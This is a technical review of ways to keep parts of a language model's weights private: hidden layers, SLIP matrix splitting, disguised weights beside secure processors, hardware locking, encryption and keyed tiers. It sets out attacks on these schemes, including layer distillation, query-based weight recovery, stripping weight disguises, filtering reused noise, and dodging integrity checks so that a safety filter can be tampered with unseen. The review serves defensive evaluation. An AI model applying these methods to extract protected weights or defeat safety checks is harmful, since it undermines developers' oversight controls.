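Hiding more layers sometimes made fine-tuning much less effective. With one of Llama2-7B's 32 layers hidden, fine-tuning raised its maths score from about 20 to 29.0, almost the 29.3 that users got with the full model. With five hidden, it reached only 21.8. Phi-2 was less sensitive. Hiding six of its 32 layers instead of two lowered its score after fine-tuning by one point. A developer that hides extra layers as a margin of safety may therefore make the public layers much less useful for fine-tuning, and would have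 to test this on its own model.

### What a ratio of 22% means

A copy with a ratio of 22% does no better than random guessing. Eight of the tests are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, and a program that guessed at random on those and scored zero on the others would have an average ratio of about 23% against Llama2-70B. These tests therefore give no evidence that the copies made with the bottom layers hidden had learned anything.

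This makes the result stronger in one way, because the attack failed completely. But it means the ratio cannot show how close the attack came to working, or how much harder one arrangement is to copy than another. For Llama2-7B, hiding 3% of the parameters, half of them or all of them gave practically the same ratio. Rebuilding one layer is surely easier than rebuilding 32, but the attack was too weak to do either.

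Hiding everything is also a poor standard of comparison, because Huang and colleagues gave that attacker a model with random weights and 51,000 examples to train it on. A real attacker would start from the best model available for download, so hidden layers can protect only the abilities that people cannot already get elsewhere. On Huang and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B averages 60.6 before any attack or further training, the same as Llama2-70B. An attacker in 2023 could have matched the larger model's average score by downloading the smaller one, without ever sending a query.

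#### Whether a stronger attack would succeed

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) propose describing attackers by how many queries they can make, how much data they have and what the interface lets them do. They examined a defence that alters a model's answers to make them less useful for training, and found that how well it appears to work depends on the attacker one assumes.

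By these measures, the main attack on the hidden layers had a generous interface but a small budget. One version could see the hidden layers' outputs, but the attack used only 51,000 examples of up to 512 tokens each. That is at most 26 million tokens, while developers train language models on trillions. One account would need about 260 days to collect that many at 100,000 tokens a day, the limit in the previous section's phishing example. A hundred accounts would need less than three days. Rate limits therefore delay this kind of attack only if the developer can stop one person from opening many accounts.

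When Huang and colleagues attacked Llama2-7B with its first layer hidden, increasing the number of examples from 51,000 to 500,000 raised the average ratio only from 25.1% to 25.5%. This is some evidence that hidden bottom layers are hard to replace, and the strongest in the paper.

The result is also slightly odd, because the attacker had 31 correct layers out of 32 and ten times as much data, and still did no better than guessing. The missing layer may be that hard to learn, or the training may never have made progress. The researchers trained the new layer at a learning rate of 0.00002, which suits small adjustments to a finished model better than training a layer from scratch. The version of the attack that imitated the hidden layers' outputs used a higher rate and also failed, which counts against the low rate as the explanation, but they report that version only for the smaller attack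 set.

Every attack also started with random weights in place of the private layers. An attacker could instead start with a copy of the nearest public layer, or with the matching layer from an older model by the same developer. Attackers can try many such variations, so a defence has to withstand the most effective one.

Attackers could also train the missing layers on ordinary text from the internet. Rate limits and account checks would not stop them, because they would not need the developer's server. This would probably take much more text than imitating the original but much less than training a whole model, though the experiments do not show how much.

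All five models date from around 2023. Current models are larger, and many are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of a layer's weights. This could make private layers harder to rebuild, since each query would reveal something about only part of a layer. It could also make them easier to replace, if the model relies mainly on a few experts in the areas an attacker cares about. The study's results don't show which is more likely, because all five models use every weight for every token.

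### How position and share change the result

Huang and colleagues also varied the position of the hidden layers in the smaller models. The table gives the ratios with one layer hidden in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B and two in Phi-2. All three models have 32 layers. The researchers calculated these ratios from average scores, so the ratio that corresponds to guessing is slightly higher than before.

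| Where the hidden layers begin | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 31% | 26% | 29% |
| Layer 17 | 37% | 29% | 73% |
| Layer 25 | 69% | 42% | 77% |
| Layer 31 | 86% | 64% | 88% |
| All layers hidden | 31% | 26% | 26% |

Keeping the bottom layers private resisted the attack in all three models, while keeping the top layers private worked badly in all three. Keeping middle layers private would have protected Mistral-7B about as well as keeping the bottom ones private, but it would have let attackers recover most of Phi-2's ability. A developer could not have predicted this difference from anything obvious about the two models.

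A plausible reason for the pattern is that an error in the first layer passes through every later layer, and those layers were trained on quite different inputs. An error near the top passes through only a few more layers, and most of the computation is already done by then.

The hidden share of the model seems to matter up to a point. Hiding 0.25% of Llama2-7B, a single matrix in the first layer, left a ratio of 85%. Hiding 1% lowered it to 56%, and hiding the whole first layer, about 3%, lowered it to the level of guessing. Difficult skills disappeared first. With 1% hidden, the copy still did fairly well at everyday reasoning but scored zero in maths and almost zero in code. The study did not test any dangerous abilities, but if they behave like maths and code, a fairly small private part could prevent users from rebuilding them even when the copy still seems competent in conversation.

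Hiding layers may not protect small models. Wherever Huang and colleagues hid layers in OPT-350M, the copy reached between 81% and 91%. A copy with everything hidden already gets 61%, so these figures overstate the attack's success, but it clearly worked. Casper and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier research that attackers have the advantage on small models and can easily reconstruct a small private part.

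Public components do not always help the attacker. *Gecko* (2026) describes an image classifier with a public part and a private part, built to protect users' data. With 6,400 queries, attackers who were free to retrain everything made a copy that was 85.7% accurate, while those who kept the complete public part fixed reached only 55.8%. The classifier is small and has little in common with a language model, but the result is a reason to measure how much the public part helps attackers in each design.

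### What the theorem proves

Huang and colleagues support their preference for hiding bottom layers with a theorem, which states that a model has a critical depth. If the hidden layer is below that depth, an attacker's copy will fail almost regardless of the weights it uses, but if the layer is above it, the copy can succeed for some models. Failure here means that, after enough layers, the copy's activations become the same for every token in the text, so they no longer distinguish one word from another.

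The theorem covers simplified layers that add a weighted average of all the tokens' activations to each token's activations. Real layers also have a feed-forward part, which holds a large share of a model's weights and transforms each token separately. The theorem also assumes that the model is infinitely deep and that the attacker's replacement weights come from a continuous random distribution.

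The proof compares two rates of growth. The part of the activations that all tokens share doubles at every layer. The differences between tokens grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1 and depends on how large the weights can be. The critical depth, as a fraction of the whole model, is

α* = log₂(2 / (1 + β)).

If β is 0.5, for example, α* is about 0.415, so according to the theorem it is better to hide a layer in the first 41% of the model. Each layer shrinks the differences by a quarter relative to the shared part. After 32 layers they are about a ten-thousandth of their original relative size, and in an infinitely deep model they vanish.

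But the same two growth rates apply to every layer of the original, so its tokens also become identical for almost any text. The original avoids this only for inputs whose shared part is exactly zero. For those inputs, an early mistake in the copy can create a shared part, with enough layers left for it to become dominant. The theorem therefore predicts a difference between the copy and the original only for these special inputs; for ordinary ones, it predicts that both will fail.

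Real language models can tell words apart at their last layer, so the simplified layers leave out something essential. The theorem also treats any inexact copy as a failure, even replacement weights that match the originals to ten decimal places, which would work almost perfectly in any real model. And the proof assumes that attention leaves the sum of all the tokens' activations unchanged, which is not true in general. For example, the sum changes if every token attends mainly to the first one. The experiments are a much better reason than the theorem to prefer bottom layers.

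### Recovering exact weights

Until recently, research on recovering a transformer's exact weights dealt mostly with isolated parts. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), for instance, analyses attention alone in a simplified setting and claims no immediate practical implications. Zheng, Chen and Dong describe the most complete attack so far in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (2026). They recovered a whole transformer layer, including its attention, feed-forward part and normalisation, from chosen inputs and the layer's output for the last token.

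Their largest layer had about a million weights, and the attack needed between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per weight. It can use fewer than one query per weight because each query returns a list of numbers. The copy's outputs were within 0.8% of the original's even in BF16, a low-precision format common for language models, and far closer in more precise formats. The recovered weights are equivalent to the originals but not always identical, since different sets of weights can produce exactly the same layer.

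If the same ratio held for one of Mistral 7B's layers, which has about 220 million weights, recovering that layer would take between 57 and 103 million queries. Even at one token per query, that is two to four times as many tokens as the 51,000-example attack could have used at most. A serious company or government could easily afford that many queries.

The ratio is far from certain to hold. Zheng and colleagues used artificial layers, and their method assumes that the layer receives no information about token order, which real models need. A developer would probably also keep several layers private, so an attacker would see only what enters the first and what leaves the last. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2026 attack by Lin and colleagues that can separate several layers, but Lin and colleagues have shown this only on small artificial models and with far higher numerical precision than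 a real server would provide.

Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked trained models, though only small image classifiers. They sent inputs directly to one feed-forward part, which they say may be possible in split deployments. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of its hidden weights with an average similarity above 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. They then used further queries to fit the remaining weights and replaced the part with their copy. The resulting model agreed with the original on more than 92% of images.

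This attack takes 2*d*² + 1 queries, where *d* is the length of the activation. In the models tested, *d* was 64. In Mistral 7B it is 4,096, so the formula gives about 34 million queries, although a larger model might need several rounds. Rounding the outputs or adding noise made the attack less successful at first, but it regained most of its success when the attackers adjusted their method. A developer can prevent this kind of access by hiding whole layers instead of only their feed-forward parts.

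Both attacks require the user to be able to send any list of numbers to the private part. A server that holds the middle or top layers allows this, but one that holds the bottom layers accepts only tokens. Carlini and colleagues list this restriction among the reasons why older methods of exact recovery do not work on commercial models. The restriction gives developers another reason to keep the bottom layers private, which does not depend on how well a particular attack was trained.

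Hiding the top layers gives extra protection if the server returns only the chosen token, because both of these attacks need the private part's raw output and a single token reveals very little of it. The substitutes that reached 78% with the last layer hidden did not need the raw output, since two of the three versions of that attack learned only from the complete model's answers. Restricting the top layers' output would therefore do more to prevent exact recovery than to prevent a working substitute.

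### The cost that nobody has measured

Casper and colleagues write that it is "not well understood" how a model's size and the share of it that is hidden affect the resources needed to rebuild the private layers. The experiments on substitutes partly show the effects of share and position, but they measure how well one attack with fairly modest resources does, not what a successful attack would require. The exact-recovery experiments do count queries, but only for single layers or parts of layers in models far smaller than any a developer would want to protect. Newer tools for testing split models mostly cover other attacks. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), for example, tests whether a server can read its users' text, not whether users can recover the server's layers.

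Larger models may be harder to rebuild. Attackers could rebuild layers anywhere in OPT-350M. In the two Phi models, they could rebuild all but the bottom pair. In the two models with 7 billion parameters, they failed to rebuild most layers in the lower half. But these models also differ in design and training data, and Huang and colleagues compared only the bottom and the top of Llama2-70B.

A better experiment would set a target score for the copy and measure the resources needed to reach it. A copy could count as successful if it closed 90% of the gap between the score from guessing and the original's score, which would remove the problem with multiple-choice tests. Researchers would then increase the attacker's resources until the copy succeeded, and repeat this for models of several sizes with different layers hidden. They should let the attacker start from the best public model and record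 the queries, computing time and money used. They should also run the same attack without the public layers to find out how much those layers help.

How hard the private layers must be to rebuild depends on how long the developer plans to keep them private. If it will publish them after three months, rebuilding them only has to take longer than that. Layers that will stay private for good have to withstand attackers who will have years to collect data and better public models to start from. There is no good estimate of the cost of rebuilding a current large model's private layers in either case.

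## Protecting private weights with masking, secure hardware or encryption

When a developer withholds whole layers, users can see what goes into the private part and often what comes out, and attackers can use this data to reconstruct the layers. Other methods try to hide the inputs and outputs too, or put the private weights on the user's machine in a form the user cannot read. Apart from Tiered Language Models, these methods come from research on preventing theft or protecting data, so the tests mostly measure how well a stolen copy does ordinary tasks, not whether an attacker could recover a dangerous ability.

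### Splitting the matrices inside a layer

Most of a layer's computation consists of multiplying activations by large tables of weights, called matrices. In *SLIP*, Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) divide each important matrix between two machines. The group, mostly at Microsoft, wanted companies to be able to run most of a model on cheap, insecure devices without exposing it to theft.

SLIP uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

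W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one direction in the input, v, and adds one direction to the output, u. Its strength is σ, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. In the important layers of several popular models, the strengths fall quickly, so a few terms account for much of the matrix's effect. The trusted machine, which could be the developer's server, keeps the strongest *k* terms, and the user gets the sum of the rest.

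The table shows this for a two-by-two matrix whose terms have strengths 10 and 2. Each row of the table is a row of the matrix.

| Whole matrix | Server's part (strength 10) | User's part (strength 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 5, 5 | 1, −1 |
| 4, 6 | 5, 5 | −1, 1 |

For the input (2, 1), the whole matrix gives (16, 14). The server's part gives (15, 15) and the user's part gives (1, −1), which add up to (16, 14).

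If the user knew both the real inputs and the real outputs, a few pairs would be enough to solve for the whole matrix. The server therefore adds random noise to the input before sending it. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, which is 101 in this example and far larger in practice.

Say the noise is (40, 75). The server sends (42, 76), and the user's machine multiplies this by its part of the matrix to get (−34, 34), or (67, 34) as remainders. The server has already worked out that the noise alone would give (−35, 35), or (66, 35). It subtracts this from the user's answer and gets (1, −1), as before. It then adds its own (15, 15) and finishes the layer.

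The user learns nothing about the input from (42, 76), because every possible input could produce that message with some choice of noise, and all choices of noise are equally likely. The result is also exact, so the model is as accurate as it would be on one machine.

### What the security proof covers

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a formal proof. It shows that a user who follows the rules but studies every message learns nothing beyond the prompt, the model's answer and the weights the user already has. The proof does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve.

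The server can also detect users who send back wrong results by checking each answer against a few secret random combinations of the weights, computed in advance. With *L* layers, a prime *p* and *n* checks per layer, the probability that a wrong result gets through is at most *L*/*p*ⁿ. For 32 layers, one check per layer and a prime of about two billion, this limit is roughly one in 67 million.

But the proof assumes that the exposed weights don't help someone copy the model. Jain and colleagues call a decomposition "safe" if anyone who can copy the model with the exposed weights could do about as well with an API alone. Neither paper establishes whether a decomposition is safe, which is what a developer most needs to know. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that every large language model has a safe decomposition.

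The proof also applies only when the developer splits every layer, and only to simple networks without attention, the part of a transformer that mixes in information from earlier tokens. Refael and colleagues describe a version for attention, but they propose splitting only the critical layers and giving users the others whole. The user's machine then computes the real input to a split layer, and if the next layer is not split, the server sends back the real output. The noise in between protects very little, because the user can solve for the layer's weight matrix from these pairs of inputs and outputs. Splitting several layers in a row hides the values between them, but the user still sees what enters and leaves the group, as in an ordinary split deployment.

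### Whether the exposed weights are useless

Refael and colleagues experimented on GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-7B, removing terms from one kind of matrix in one layer at a time. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. For some kinds of matrix, removing fewer than ten terms raised perplexity from around 10 to the thousands.

This small change does a lot of damage, but the amount of damage is weak evidence of how hard it is to repair. The SOLID method for choosing hidden layers has the same limitation. Refael and colleagues tested repair only on Phi-2. They fine-tuned a small add-on to the exposed model for ten passes through a public set of instructions. The repair failed when users held between 92% and 97.5% of the model, and became easier when they held more.

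In the two-by-two example, the user has a better attack. The user's part turns the input (1, 1) into (0, 0), so the user can tell that the missing term acts in exactly that direction and only has to find its strength, 10. Refael and colleagues show that users can recover a single missing term from a small number of queries, so they require the server to keep more than one.

Keeping more terms private adds limited protection. If *k* terms of a square matrix are private and none of the matrix's terms has zero strength, the published part reveals the *k* missing input directions and *k* missing output directions, leaving only *k*² unknown numbers. With ten private terms in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an attacker would have to find 100 numbers rather than nearly 17 million weights. The 100 numbers would be much easier to learn from ordinary text than a whole layer.

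Rounding the published weights would blur this clue. Filling the missing directions with random values before publishing the weights, and having the server subtract their effect, would be more reliable. Jain and colleagues' proof would still apply, because it works for any way of writing a matrix as a sum of two parts. Until someone tests this kind of attack, the Phi-2 result is weak evidence that the exposed weights are safe to publish.

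### What SLIP leaves for users and costs the server

Users cannot freely fine-tune the matrices that SLIP splits. The server's correction fully removes the noise only if the user's machine applies the unmodified weights. After fine-tuning, the remaining noise would ruin the result, and the server's checks would reject it. Refusals are therefore harder to remove than in a split by layers, but legitimate customisation is also impossible unless the user sends the new weights to the developer.

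If the developer splits every layer, users also can no longer study the model's real activations, because they see only disguised numbers. The server receives the prompt as text and computes the reply, so it can filter both. SLIP is then essentially an API whose customers supply much of the computing power.

Even the saving in computing power is doubtful. To prepare the correction, the server has to multiply the noise by the user's part of the matrix. If the noise is new for every token, this takes as much work as the multiplication the server hands over to the user. The server can do this work in advance, perhaps when demand is low, but can't avoid it.

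Refael and colleagues call this preparation expensive, but their speed estimate evidently leaves it out. They simulated a simplified Llama 2 made only of feed-forward layers, a third of which were split. Computation took about 150 milliseconds on the user's device and less than one on the server, while data transfer took 71. The server did 1.5% of the operations. That share may also be too small to be secure, because repairing Phi-2 became easier once users held more than 97.5% of it.

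### Disguised weights beside a secure processor

Another approach puts everything on the user's machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. Many TEEs are too slow and have too little memory for a language model. Some have only 128 megabytes, while one matrix from LLaMA-3 8B can take up 224 megabytes in the number format these systems use.

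Designers therefore divide the work between the TEE and the graphics processor (GPU), which the user controls. The GPU holds disguised weights and does the large multiplications. The TEE does the light calculations and keeps a secret key, which it uses to convert the GPU's disguised results into the correct ones. Because this all happens on one machine, the model can in principle work offline, unlike a model that depends on a remote server.

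It is hard to find a disguise that hides the weights but is quick to undo. Adding a completely random number to every weight would hide the weights perfectly, but correcting for those numbers would take the TEE as long as doing the original multiplication. Practical systems use lighter disguises, such as changing the order of a matrix's columns, multiplying each column by a secret number or adding a simple pattern.

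These masks can leave a lot visible. If a column contains the numbers 3 and 4 and the TEE doubles them, the GPU holds 6 and 8. The column is longer but points in the same direction. When a company has fine-tuned a public model, most columns still point in nearly the same direction as in the original, so an attacker can match the masked columns to the public ones by their direction.

#### A weakness shared by several systems

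Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that ArrowCloak, TSQP, LoRO and several other systems all disguise weights with combinations of the same four operations. Even the strongest combination exposes enough of the directions of the weight matrices' columns for an attacker to recover a working model.

The four models attacked had between 86 million and 1.54 billion parameters and were fine-tuned to classify text or images. The attacker knew which public model each one came from and had up to 1% of the training data. Disguising the weights gave almost no protection, since the recovered copies averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 91% for copies made with full access to the weights. An attacker who had the public model and the data but not the disguised weights reached only 62.5%.

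Some systems regularly change how they disguise the weights, to stop attackers from collecting information about the disguise. Zhou and colleagues found that this can backfire, because an attacker can compare several disguised versions of the same weights.

They also designed a stronger disguise, which mixes columns and rows. It lowered the copies' average accuracy to about 62%, no better than ignoring the disguised weights. But they tested it only against their existing attack, not one adapted to it, and they do not claim it is secure in general.

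The attack relies on comparison with a public model, which limits how far these results apply to staged release. If a developer has trained an entirely new model, attackers have no original to compare it with. The attack is more relevant to a company that has fine-tuned somebody else's open-weight model and wants to hide the changes.

#### Why ArrowCloak's security argument failed

ArrowCloak's designers introduced it in 2025 after breaking several earlier methods of disguising weights. It adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column of a weight matrix, so that the columns no longer point in the same directions as in the public model. They argued that undoing this would require solving Learning with Errors, a problem about equations with small random errors that cryptographers believe is hard.

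Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) show in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that the argument doesn't work. ArrowCloak's designers had written their scheme in the form of a Learning with Errors problem, but particular cases of a hard problem can be easy. Factoring large numbers is hard in general, but it is easy to find a factor of an even number. The designers needed to show that a method for breaking ArrowCloak would also solve Learning with Errors, and they had not. Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in how the argument handled rounding and randomness.

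ArrowCloak's proof failed, and the system also turned out to be easy to break. It uses the same secret direction throughout a matrix, so an attacker can detect that direction by looking at all the columns together. Liu and colleagues estimated the direction and removed it. Their rebuilt classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. The attack needed no training data and no queries to the protected model, although in the main tests the attackers had the exact public model from which each protected model was derived.

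Using more secret directions makes the copies worse but requires more arithmetic in the TEE. On one model that labels reviews as positive or negative, 512 directions reduced the copy's agreement with the original to 48%, about what a coin toss would give. But undoing the disguise then took the TEE as much arithmetic as running all the protected multiplications itself. With 256 directions, it took half as much, but the copy still agreed with the original 74% of the time.

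#### Reusing noise

Some systems also add noise to the activations that the TEE sends to the GPU, much as SLIP does. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) examines a shortcut that makes this practical. At startup, the TEE prepares a small set of noise vectors, for example ten, and computes their effects. It then mixes them in random proportions whenever it needs noise.

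The shortcut makes the protected model much faster. On a protected LLaMA-3 8B with a 128-token prompt, fresh noise delayed the first token of the reply by 187 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for prepared noise. Even with the shortcut, the protected model produced 18 tokens per second, compared with 240 for an unprotected one.

But mixtures of ten vectors all lie in a space of at most ten dimensions. An attacker with slightly more than ten samples can identify that space and filter out the noise. Saini and colleagues used this to break a simulated version of the TransLinkGuard system completely. At the size of LLaMA-3 8B, recovering one layer's secrets took about six minutes, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one layer took about 100 minutes. Preparing more noise vectors slowed the attack but didn't prevent it, and the attack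 didn't need a public model for comparison.

The same weakness affects how Soter and TSQP check the GPU's computations. They hide test inputs among the real data, but make those inputs from a small prepared set. An attacker can learn to recognise the tests, return correct results for them and tamper with everything else. A developer relying on these checks to keep a safety filter working could therefore miss the tampering.

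Saini and colleagues list SLIP among the systems that follow the same pattern of adding noise, outsourcing a multiplication and removing the noise. They did not attack SLIP, and their result does not apply to it as specified, because SLIP draws each noise vector from the full range of possible values. SLIP's security proof depends on this.

A version of SLIP that saved time by mixing its noise from a few stored vectors would not be covered by the security proof and would probably have the same flaw. Developers may have less reason to take this shortcut than they do with TEE systems, because SLIP's trusted machine can be a server with its own fast GPUs. Even so, anyone who deploys SLIP should check how the software generates its noise. If the server used the same noise for two messages, the user could subtract one from the other and learn exactly how the two activations differed.

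### Locking the whole model to secure hardware

Zhou and colleagues excluded GPUs with built-in confidential computing, such as NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, from their attacks. These chips extend the protected area to the GPU itself, so the system doesn't need to send disguised weights to an untrusted processor. Saini and colleagues note that this hardware is beginning to make it possible to run entire large models securely.

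In the most practical form of hardware locking, the developer publishes the weights as an encrypted file. To run the model, the customer's chip sends the developer a signed statement of what hardware and software it is using (attestation). If the developer accepts the statement, it sends a key that only the chip's protected area can use, so the customer has all the weights but cannot read them.

Hardware locking could ease the conflict between privacy and monitoring in split models. A developer can place a filter in the protected area beside the model to check prompts and replies without sending them to anyone. A hospital, for example, could keep its records in the building, and the user could not switch off the filter or remove the model's refusals. The developer could also issue keys that expire, then stop renewing them for a customer who misused the model, or for everyone if a serious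 problem emerged.

Users would give up much of what makes open weights useful, though. They could not inspect activations, and they could fine-tune the model only in ways the developer's software allowed. They would also need supported hardware. Liu and colleagues say mature support is largely confined to NVIDIA's recent server chips, so most people with a personal computer could not use it.

No one has proved that the hardware keeps the data inside it secret. The developer has to trust the manufacturer's design, and an attacker may have physical access to the machine for years. Zhou and colleagues cite research that recovered information about models by watching traffic between a computer's parts or by deliberately causing memory errors. They and the other researchers who studied disguised weights assumed that the TEE was secure, so their results don't show how well it would withstand such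 attacks.

A failure would also be more serious than in a split deployment, because someone who extracted the weights from a single locked machine could publish the complete model. Putting only a few layers in secure hardware doesn't help much, since the user already has the rest.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, protects the weights with mathematics instead of secure hardware. A computer given the encrypted forms of 3 and 4, for example, can produce the encrypted form of 7. A language model needs billions of additions and multiplications, along with other functions that the system has to approximate with those two operations.

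The user would hold the encrypted weights and run the calculation, but the answer would also be encrypted. The developer would have to decrypt each answer, because a user who had the key could decrypt the weights too.

Encryption gives a stronger security guarantee than disguising the weights. Many encryption schemes rest on the Learning with Errors problem and have the proper mathematical link to it, which ArrowCloak lacks even though it invokes the same problem. However, a model like Mistral 7B is roughly a hundred times too large, or more, for the existing systems that Casper and colleagues cite.

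Cryptographic obfuscation would be even better for users. It aims to turn a program into a form that anyone can run offline but nobody can understand. This is close to what a developer of a locked model would want, but it is much further from being practical. Refael and colleagues cite an estimate for a function that only checks whether 32 bits are all ones. The obfuscated version would take 23.5 minutes to prepare, 11.6 gigabytes to store and 77 seconds to run once.

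### Hiding an ability behind a key

Tiered Language Models, a method from El Feghali and colleagues, publishes every weight and uses a secret key to unlock a private ability, without special hardware or encryption. The key rearranges about 5% of the weights by swapping small parts of the model, such as a neuron in one layer with a neuron in another.

The model has to learn to work in both arrangements. During the initial training on public data, the developer trains the swappable weights only in the keyed arrangement and the other 95% of the weights in both, and the public model comes to depend mainly on that 95%. The developer then trains the swappable weights on private data in the keyed arrangement, with a penalty if the public model's predictions change. Training the keyed arrangement on one step in twenty is enough, so the initial training takes about 5% more compute.

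After instruction training, the keyed version of the 650-million-parameter model won more than 85% of comparisons on a standard test, up from about 50%, while the public version won about 15%. The 180-million-parameter model recalled all 400 facts about invented people when given the key and none without it.

El Feghali and colleagues report that fine-tuning does not easily extract the private ability and that part of the key is not enough to unlock it. The second finding matters because, if each correct swap slightly improved the private ability, an attacker could find the key one swap at a time. However, there is no proof that such an attack is impossible, and the 2026 attacks on disguised weights show how quickly a scheme can fail once other researchers examine it.

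The method also cannot prevent users from training the same ability into the public model. Anyone with the weights and enough Spanish text can train the model to write Spanish without the key. The method is therefore most useful when the private training data is hard to obtain, such as unpublished laboratory results, and adds little protection for knowledge that is available online.

### How the methods compare

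The table covers the main evidence for each method. The model sizes for SLIP and TEE partition refer to different kinds of tests, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| Method | Guarantee | Largest model tested | Overhead | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIP | Proof that masked messages reveal nothing, if the developer splits every layer and the exposed weights are useless to a copier | 7 billion parameters for damage, 2.7 billion for repair | At least one exchange for each split layer, and noise preparation as costly as the work handed over | Users can recover a single hidden term; splitting only some layers exposes real inputs and outputs |
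| TEE partition | No proof that the disguised weights are safe | 8 billion for speed, single layers of a 405-billion-parameter model for attacks | 18 tokens per second instead of 240 on LLaMA-3 8B, even with reused noise | Attackers have recovered weights from light disguises and filtered out reused noise |
| Hardware locking | Trust in the chip's manufacturer | Entire large models, according to Saini and colleagues | Recent server hardware | Physical attacks and leaks through a computer's other parts have exposed some models in TEEs |
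| Homomorphic encryption | Proof that depends on a problem cryptographers believe is hard | Tens of millions | Too high for current language models | Does not scale |
| Tiered Language Models | Experiments by the method's designers | 650 million | About 5% more initial training | Anyone who obtains the key can unlock the model for good |

None of these methods prevents ordinary distillation. Refael and colleagues say they know of no rigorous defence against it, only measures such as limiting queries or adding noise to replies. A developer can easily apply these measures when every request passes through its server, but with hardware locking it would have to build them into the software in the protected area.

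For a large model today, developers can realistically either keep some layers on a server or lock the whole model to confidential GPUs. Locking is better for customers such as hospitals, which need privacy and can afford the hardware. Keeping layers on a server is better for researchers who want to study and fine-tune most of the model. It also lets the developer limit queries or close accounts if an attack starts to work, whereas someone who owns the hardware running a locked model can attack it unobserved for as long as they like.

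## What splitting costs in speed and in competition with downloadable models

Keeping private layers on a server lets a developer control every token, but the user has to wait for the network each time the model generates one. Casper and colleagues call this overhead "a fundamental limitation" compared with other ways of deploying a model.

### The speed limit

The speed of a split model depends on four quantities:

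tokens per second = *a* / (*k* × *R* + *C*)

*R* is the round-trip time, and *C* is the time the two machines together spend computing. *k* is the number of round trips in one step of generation, and *a* is the number of tokens the step adds. In the simplest case, *a* and *k* are both 1. With a round trip of 80 milliseconds and 43 milliseconds of computing, the speed is then 1 / (0.080 + 0.043), or about 8 tokens per second.

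| Round-trip time | Round trips per step | Tokens per step | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 1 | 1 | 8.1 |
| 20 ms | 1 | 1 | 15.9 |
| 80 ms | 4 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 80 ms | 32 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 80 ms | 1 | 3 | 24.4 |

A model needs four round trips if its private layers are in four separate places, because the activations have to travel to the server and back for each place. A method like SLIP would need at least 32 if the developer used it on every layer of a 32-layer model.

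Shortening the round trip increases speed more than using faster computers does. Starting from 8.1 tokens per second, halving the round-trip time raises the speed to 12, while halving the computing time raises it to 9.9.

The formula leaves out the time needed to send data over the connection. This hardly matters for a single token, since 8 KB takes about 3 milliseconds at 20 megabits per second, but it matters a lot for long prompts. In a middle split of a model the size of Mistral 7B, a 10,000-token document becomes about 80 MB of activations. Uploading them takes 6.5 seconds at 100 megabits per second and 33 seconds at 20, and the server must then send the same amount back. If the private layers are at the bottom, the user uploads only the tokens, so only the download is slow.

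### Measured speeds

The 43 milliseconds of computing come from Cunningham's experiments with Mistral 7B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo. The user's machine had an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, and the rented server had an A100, a data-centre card. The two machines communicated over the public internet.

| Time per token | Mistral 7B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 77.4 ms | 78.5 ms |
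| User's graphics card | 26.2 ms | 24.4 ms |
| Server's graphics card | 15.9 ms | 21.1 ms |
| Packing and unpacking data | 1.0 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Total | 120.2 ms | 124.7 ms |

The network took up about 64% of the time for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. The split models produced 8.3 and 8.0 tokens per second. The RTX 3090 running all of Mistral 7B produced about 39, nearly five times as many.

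At 39 tokens per second, the card needs about 26 milliseconds per token for all 32 layers. In the split model, it spent the same time on only four layers and the output step, so much of that time was probably software overhead. Better software would not make the split model much faster at this distance. Even if the card needed only 4 milliseconds, the split model would produce only about 10 tokens per second.

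A developer withholding layers for safety would give the user 28 layers and keep four, roughly the reverse of Cunningham's arrangement. At the speeds these cards can reach, computing would take about 25 milliseconds in total, and the model would again generate around 10 tokens per second.

The route messages take can matter more than distance. Cunningham rented graphics cards in Texas from two companies. One sent all traffic through Virginia, which raised the round-trip time to between 200 and 400 milliseconds and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens per second. With the other, a round trip took 80 to 100 milliseconds, and the split model reached about 11 tokens per second. That speed is hard to reconcile with the formula, because it leaves at most 11 milliseconds per token for computing. The figure of 8 tokens per second is better documented, because Cunningham timed each part of the process separately.

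#### Larger models

Cunningham has not run larger models, but estimates 6 to 7 tokens per second for one with 70 billion parameters and 3 to 5 for one with 405 billion. Splitting should slow larger models by a smaller proportion, because their computing takes longer but the network round trip does not. The speed estimates assume that a powerful server does most of the computing. If the user holds most of the layers, the speed also depends on what hardware the user can afford.

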